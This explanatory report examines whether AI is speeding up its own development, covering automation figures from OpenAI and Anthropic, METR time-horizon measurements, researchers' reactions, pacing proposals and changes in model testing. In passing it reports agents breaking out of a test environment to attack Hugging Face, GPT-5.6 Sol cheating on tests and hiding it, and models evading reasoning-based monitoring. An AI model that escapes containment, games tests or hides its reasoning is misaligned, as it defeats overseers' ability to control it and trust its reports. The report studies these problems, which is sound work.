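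So the "intern" still fails about two-thirds of the time when given a day's work without human help. The two claims are compatible because the September definition allows human direction, which OpenAI said agents needed. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also varied greatly by type of task. The figures below come from OpenAI's November report and an account of it on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

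| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Uneven progress like this limits the overall speed-up. If half the time on a project goes on work that agents make ten times faster, and they can't help with the other half, the project still takes 55% as long as before. The work they can't help with then takes up nearly all of the researchers' time. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

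According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers give to agents. The ideas behind new models still came mostly from people. Post-training staff credited people with every core idea they named behind the latest two models. However, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

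Agent use has grown much faster than any measure of progress. Between May and October, agent working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day. Yet on OpenAI's version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. iXBT also notes that OpenAI's models score higher on that version than on the original. The full effect may take time to appear, because agents working in October were mostly helping to build models that didn't exist yet.

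OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone willing to lose 40% of the team values agents as though they made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a large gain, but it's hard to reconcile with the answers from Anthropic's polls. If agents really made everyone 12 times as productive, a team could lose nine-tenths of its members and still produce more than the full team would without agents.

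OpenAI later released another measure, the pre-training loss of its models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. That looks like a sharp acceleration, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI is right, a company's progress can speed up sharply while AI does a growing share of the work, even if AI is not the main reason for the speedup.

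### Will the acceleration continue?

A single year of fast progress is consistent with very different futures. If Anthropic's pace doubled again each year, three years, counting the past one, would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress at the old rate. If the pace stayed at double the old rate, they would bring six. If the past year was a one-off and the pace fell back to normal, they would bring four.

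A new technique can cause a one-off jump in progress without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built early in 2026, was a big jump on its own. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people responsible for the advances, and they confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

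METR's data from unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and including its newest models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure in its technical report on Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could still conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal scores rule this out. He may be right, though a few months of scores on the company's own index are weak evidence of a trend.

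Anthropic may also have been catching up. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's can both be true. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal rate would have been 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

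**The speedup may be limited to tasks that are easy to check.** The index consists of benchmarks, which need answers that a program can mark. METR listed this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Naam calculates from data on real work that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the ECI are more than 30 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied.

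Some of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth as long. The choice of 80% matters too. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that low level of reliability, the length of task they could manage roughly doubled in seven months, even allowing for some change in the mix of tasks. Naam gives strong evidence that agents are still unreliable, but weaker evidence about how fast they are improving.

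Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue would be a useful check on AI progress because customers pay for more than benchmark scores, but combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

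Even if AI speeds up only tasks that are easy to check, that could lead to further speed-ups, because much of AI research is easy to check. For example, a program can measure whether a change to the training code lowers the loss. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was far behind them at choosing goals. Better execution speeds up the search for improvements as long as people still have good ideas to test.

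**Compounding.** Whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work. That improvement will take 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%, as long as the last one, and if the pattern holds, each will take less time than the one before. If the next improvement takes 70% more work instead, it will take 113% as long, and progress will slow down even though the models keep getting better. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback and asked whether it could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

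Some people close to the work expect AI to speed up its own development strongly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many basic advances in pre-training could start arriving in quick succession as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where an upgrade to one model led to a rapid series of answers to long-standing questions. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But he extrapolated from a rise over six months, and the work that remains includes choosing what to research, where Claude is weakest.

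METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and that it wasn't confident in its current view.

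## How have researchers reacted, and what did they do differently?

Researchers risk very little by saying that AI is worrying. Revising a forecast means admitting a mistake, changing research field can mean abandoning years of expertise, and resigning means giving up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. The risk of signing a public demand depends on what the signer's employer thinks of it. A reaction that involves risk or sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere, although sincere people can still be wrong.

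### Saying they were worried

Douglas Hofstadter once thought human-like AI was centuries away and, unusually, left a written record of his earlier opinion. In June 2022 he published in The Economist absurd questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, with its confident and equally absurd answers. He concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing. He attributed this to a series of results. Programs had beaten people at chess and then Go, machine translation had improved, and then language models had begun to answer hard questions in ordinary prose. He was especially puzzled that networks that pass information in only one direction could do this, because he had expected thinking to need loops.

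By 2026 some of the people building the models were worried too. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Reuters, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. His colleague Boaz Barak said staff were starting to feel the scale of what was possible, and that it could end very badly in many ways. These remarks are evidence of the mood at OpenAI, but the site doesn't quote either man naming a result that prompted his concern or an earlier forecast that progress had outpaced.

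In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls a night in mid-2023 when a result from a project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people. He also admits that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, though he gives no example.

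Pachocki strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed until AI drives its own development. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

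Yet OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improvement, because Pachocki thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. On the day his essay appeared, the company announced that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Pachocki's position is coherent if only the leading labs can influence how self-improvement develops. But a lab could use the same argument to justify continuing at almost any level of danger. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but he gives no specific test for when that would be.

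Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his position more openly. In June, he opened *Policy on the AI Exponential* by complaining that political institutions were too slow to keep up with AI. By September, he also thought the companies had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he had become convinced of this "over the last few months".

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as companies used it to help build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike most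 expressions of worry, this warning gives a time frame, so people can check it in 2027. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

### Revising a forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That week he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". One result that helped change his mind was that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do, partly because many copies can share whatever one of them learns.

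That summer, Yoshua Bengio also estimated that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. He had previously expected it to take decades or even centuries, but ChatGPT changed his mind. Both men were describing their old estimates from memory, so we can't be sure how much their views shifted.

Changes in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are easier to follow because he publishes his dates. At the start of 2026, his median date for AI taking over coding was mid-2028. In November, Mother Jones quoted him saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI takes over coding before the intelligence explosion, so the quote implies that he had moved his coding date at least several months earlier.

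Mother Jones also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Neither statement is much use as a forecast, because Cotra's "naively" leaves it unclear how far she trusted the calculation and Christiano gave no probability. Six months without either event would therefore not prove him wrong.

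### What would change their minds?

Before the events of 2026, Severin Field asked researchers what evidence would change their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits or elsewhere in industry. The interviews covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do this, and what the risks and remedies were.

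Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, such as the difficulty of having an idea that changes the whole field. People at the companies discussed AI self-improvement regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. One PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being mocked as crackpots.

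One researcher who had left a leading company attributed the difference to experience, because people inside the labs had seen repeated arguments against further progress turn out to be false. Sceptics pointed out that the labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some interviewees also noted that believers leave academia to join the labs. All of these explanations are plausible, and 25 interviews aren't enough to distinguish between them.

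The study has weaknesses. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who found the subject silly were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field developed the categories alone and used Claude to sort people's positions for the charts. Some counts are also hard to reconcile. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep such systems for internal use, but the results section reports this view for only half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly.

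Still, the milestones that participants named are useful because Field recorded them before the events of 2026. By early December 2026, the record on seven of them looked like this:

| Milestone named in 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A 40-hour time horizon | Unconfirmed; the highest published figure is "at least" 16 hours |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Reached for proofs in Lean, but not shown for ordinary software |
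| Researchers ten times as productive | Claimed in Anthropic's staff polls, which METR considered very weak evidence |
| AI proposes a new approach to post-training that works on a large model | Not reached at OpenAI, where staff credited people with every core post-training idea they named |
| Companies keep very advanced systems for internal use | Partly reached; Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong unreleased models |
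| Models stop reasoning in a form people can read | Partly reached, on Pachocki's account |
| Models become about equally good at different tasks | Not reached; success rates for OpenAI's agents ran from 25% to 79% |

The participant who chose the 40-hour horizon expected AI to reach it after about five doublings of four months each, in spring 2027, so it isn't overdue. A model may already have reached it unnoticed, since according to Anthropic, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

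It is harder to judge whether the code milestone was met. A professor in China had asked for 10,000 lines, thinking of an AI that could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17 million lines, but they were in Lean, which rejects any incorrect proof. An AI writing Lean can therefore keep trying until it succeeds, whereas ordinary software can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

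Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. That prediction has held up well. Anthropic reports that AI could reproduce published research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark for this 15 months later, while the ideas behind new models still come mostly from people.

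### Changing research field

Bengio revised his dates and also changed his research. He had spent his career making neural networks more capable, and after 2023 he turned to making them safe, which meant giving up a lead in one subject to become a relative newcomer in another. He went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own.

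Pachocki and Amodei haven't made that kind of move. Both still lead organisations that build frontier models and argue that they can do more good there. Pachocki adds that much of the progress on safety has come from work on capabilities. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until there were models that reasoned in writing. That is a fair point, but it also means he can become much more worried without changing what he works on.

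### Signing a public demand

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatories the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

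For most of them, signing probably carried little risk. Amodei and Pachocki signed too, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A copy of the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signatories from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, together about three-quarters of the total. Google had 191 and Meta 62. But 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them did see a risk. The list doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues declined to sign.

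The statement is also weaker evidence about the technology than the number of signatories suggests. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which describes the companies' opinion. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find that the statement implies three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubted the first claim could still sign because they wanted that option in case it turned out to be true.

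### Leaving a job

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, signed the July statement and resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing a share sale that could have valued it at $2 trillion, so leaving may have cost him a lot of money. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, because the complaint Axios quotes is about the companies' behavior.

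Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. A person can share Coxon's fears and still stay if they think someone worried should be doing the safety work.

Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75 and near retirement, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

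### Researchers who were not persuaded

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Yann LeCun didn't change his mind. He thinks text is too narrow a source for language models to learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. He argues that a system needs this kind of experience to understand how the physical world works.

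LeCun has also argued that models which write one word at a time are bound to drift off course, because a small chance of error at each word compounds over a long answer. The same compounding makes a 20-step task much harder than a single step. Both arguments are weaker for newer models, which can notice and fix some of their mistakes. The long proofs of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of LeCun's argument, though those models had Lean to check for errors.

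In January 2022 he said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon gave the right answer to the example he had chosen, though a right answer in words may fall short of the understanding he had in mind.

The psychologist Gary Marcus raises a different objection, arguing that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so reliable AI will also need explicit rules and symbols. An AI that writes proofs for Lean to check is arguably the kind of combination he recommends, so both he and his opponents can cite the mathematics results of 2026 as support. At the end of 2024 he committed himself more clearly than most people on either side by making a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus bet that by the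 end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks, which include writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI may keep improving quickly but expects its effects to be gradual. He explains why in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra. He argues that AI agents will often have to learn by doing real work inside organisations, where mistakes are expensive. A user can ignore a poor report from an AI research tool, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the user's money.

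Narayanan also explained what would change his mind. One example would be an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra suggested another, an inside look at AI companies that showed them letting their systems lead teams and control significant amounts of money. Narayanan called that "really strong evidence".

A year later there were two partial views inside the companies, and neither showed quite this. OpenAI's agents still failed at most day-long tasks without human help, and Anthropic had removed most of METR's best evidence. Narayanan and Cotra both have good reason to want more. According to Mother Jones, Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

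The same article cites unnamed critics who take AI's risks seriously but doubt that a runaway explosion is coming. They argue that recent progress came alongside enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and that AI could still transform many fields without one.

### How much should the reactions persuade us?

The alarmed statements of November are not independent of each other, since they came within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, which Mother Jones calls the most influential new evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a report is three times as likely to appear if an intelligence explosion is near as if it isn't. Someone who thought the chance was 10% should then raise it to 25%. Three independent reports of equal strength would justify raising it to 75%. If three experts are alarmed by the same report, the estimate should still rise only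 to 25%, unless they also know something that the report leaves out.

Social ties make the problem worse. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. These ties don't make their conclusions wrong, but they do mean that a long list of worried researchers can be weaker evidence than it looks. The same caution applies to academics, who told Field that scepticism was part of their culture.

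A warning that AI will soon improve itself can also serve as a sales pitch. Amodei called for restraint while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, a tension that Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also noted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that investors had put $650 million into one start-up pursuing self-improving AI and $50 million into another. When OpenAI released its latest model, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said that "AGI has arrived".

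People can also profit from being reassuring about AI. The week before Pachocki's essay, Altman, who has a product to sell, told Bloomberg TV that the industry hadn't done enough to communicate AI's benefits. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on his alternative to language models, so he now has a commercial reason to call them a dead end.

The most persuasive statements are those that go against the speaker's interest, such as Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's November figures may be another example, because they showed only a small speed-up and the company benefits from looking fast. But modest figures could also help it avoid regulation.

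### What they did afterwards

Hinton, Bengio and Coxon changed their own working lives. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, postponed its next big training run and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

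The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the details, he raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that dangerous AI might be six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

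OpenAI's first pause came before Pachocki's essay, and the September one followed a security incident, so neither can be credited to the essay. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to act, so signing didn't require them to change their own work.

Pachocki's earlier worry may have had more effect than his public one. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the written reasoning from users. He says the company wanted to avoid pressure to train the model's reasoning to look good, because researchers could then no longer trust it when looking for bad intentions. He admits that hiding the reasoning also made the model harder for competitors to copy, but says this mattered less.

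## How have surprises changed the way AI systems are tested?

AI models have repeatedly become too capable for the tests used to measure them. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The MATH benchmark took about four years to become saturated, and some of its successors have taken little more than a year.

In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes an October 2025 estimate that models at the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath as a whole, and a May 2026 newsletter headed "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks". According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

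Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in six months. The test puts a model into small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, then 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September.

These figures are not fully comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the 2025 models may have deserved higher scores, since a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. But these errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best 2025 model had been denied credit for a correct answer on every one, it would still have scored below half.

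Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend partly on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, so it is the fair comparison with 0.5% and the better measure of progress. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. That higher score is arguably more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

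Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for older models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks it uses to estimate time horizons from 170 to 228 and measured some old models again. Although the models had not changed, the horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

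### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum score, so in principle it can remain useful for longer than an exam can as models improve. METR first hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

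METR prepares the model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a suitable harness and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times. Programs and human reviewers check the attempts for cheating. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. It can be written as

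p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a very gentle slope, with a k of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still succeed about 40% of the time on a 24-hour task, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

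The 50% success rate is also an average over quite different tasks. In one version of METR's data, GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager therefore could not tell from the horizon alone whether GPT-5 would do a particular task reliably.

### Why METR ran out of long tasks

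To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures and the assumed shape of the curve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

In January METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the others. It said then that few tasks remained that the newest models couldn't do. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are slow to make because timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working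 weeks.

When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October, the last logged update was from May. METR has kept testing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but much of its published work since the summer has been incident investigations and reviews of companies' risk reports.

Another set of time-horizon tasks is nearly saturated too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must do without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had made a median prediction that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This surprise complicates monitoring for companies that read their models' reasoning, because a model can probably do longer tasks than expected without writing any out.

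### What cheating does to a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke METR's test in another way, by cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide this.

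METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it counts the model's cheating attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives 11.3 hours if they count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Tabbit (2026) gives 71 hours under a third treatment, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these values reliable.

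The lowest value rests on the assumption that Sol could not have done the tasks honestly, which a cheating attempt doesn't prove. The highest value comes from counting a broken test as completed work. Averaging the three values would not fix this, because they measure different things. The most important finding for safety, that Sol was both willing and able to tamper with its surroundings, doesn't appear in any of them.

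METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's own reports of cheating and concealment because it saw them as evidence that the company could detect serious misbehaviour. That is reasonable, but the reports cover only the cheating that somebody noticed.

### Testing earlier and more often

If abilities can appear quickly, testing only at release leaves long periods in which they could go unnoticed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, therefore committed the company to testing a model whenever its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training, such as better prompts. A revision in October 2024 extended the three months to six, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

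A rule requiring tests at every fourfold increase in compute would have helped with GPT-3's arithmetic. The largest version took about 13 times as much compute as the one before it, so the rule would have required at least one test in between, while the ability was still growing. Setting a maximum time between tests is harder. At the rate METR measured in January for models since 2024, time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) doubled every 89 days. A company testing every three months would find a doubling each time, and one testing every six months would find a fourfold increase. Tests at any interval will also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

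Testers have also begun testing models earlier. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested before its release. Two months later METR argued that models could be dangerous even before release. A company's staff may use a new model for months, someone may steal it, and the model may damage the company's systems. The attacks that models carried out during tests in 2026 made this argument much more convincing.

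Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly during development, according to its system card, the report published with the model. METR (2025) went further in a November 2025 progress report, announcing regular reviews of each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. These reviews should catch risks from unreleased models and weak internal controls, which a test of the finished product would miss. But unfinished models are hard to test well, because their developers haven't yet learned how to get the best performance from them.

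For some releases, companies save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic also checked Opus 5 for new worrying tendencies. However, any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and two models with equal overall ability can differ in one dangerous skill.

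### Looking for what standard tests miss

Testers now put more effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in the joint government evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biological research questions but sometimes beat them when it had bioinformatics tools. Testers who left out the tools would have underestimated it. For METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals.

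Even careful testers can't be sure they have found a model's limit. When METR moved its old tasks from one testing system to another, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Much of this may be noise, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on the old system, so a testing system that works well for one model may hold another back.

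Another response is to give models problems without known answers. In September 2026 Epoch introduced a benchmark of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which models must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Training data can't contain the solutions, and Lean can check a proof that no person has seen before. The drawback is that the benchmark can't distinguish between models that solve none of the questions, even though such models may still be better than most mathematicians.

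Open-ended trials test a model in conditions closer to ordinary life. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its office for a month, setting prices, choosing stock and talking to customers. TIME's *Anthropic Let Claude Run a Shop. Things Got Weird* recounts that employees talked it into discounts by appealing to fairness. Claude also ordered about 40 tungsten cubes because of an office joke and sold most of them at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

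Trials like this are useful because they reveal failures, and sometimes abilities, that their designers hadn't imagined. Nobody would have written a benchmark question about tungsten cubes, for example. But this was a single run of one shop for one month, with one set-up, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen. Better tools might also have made Claude a much better shopkeeper.

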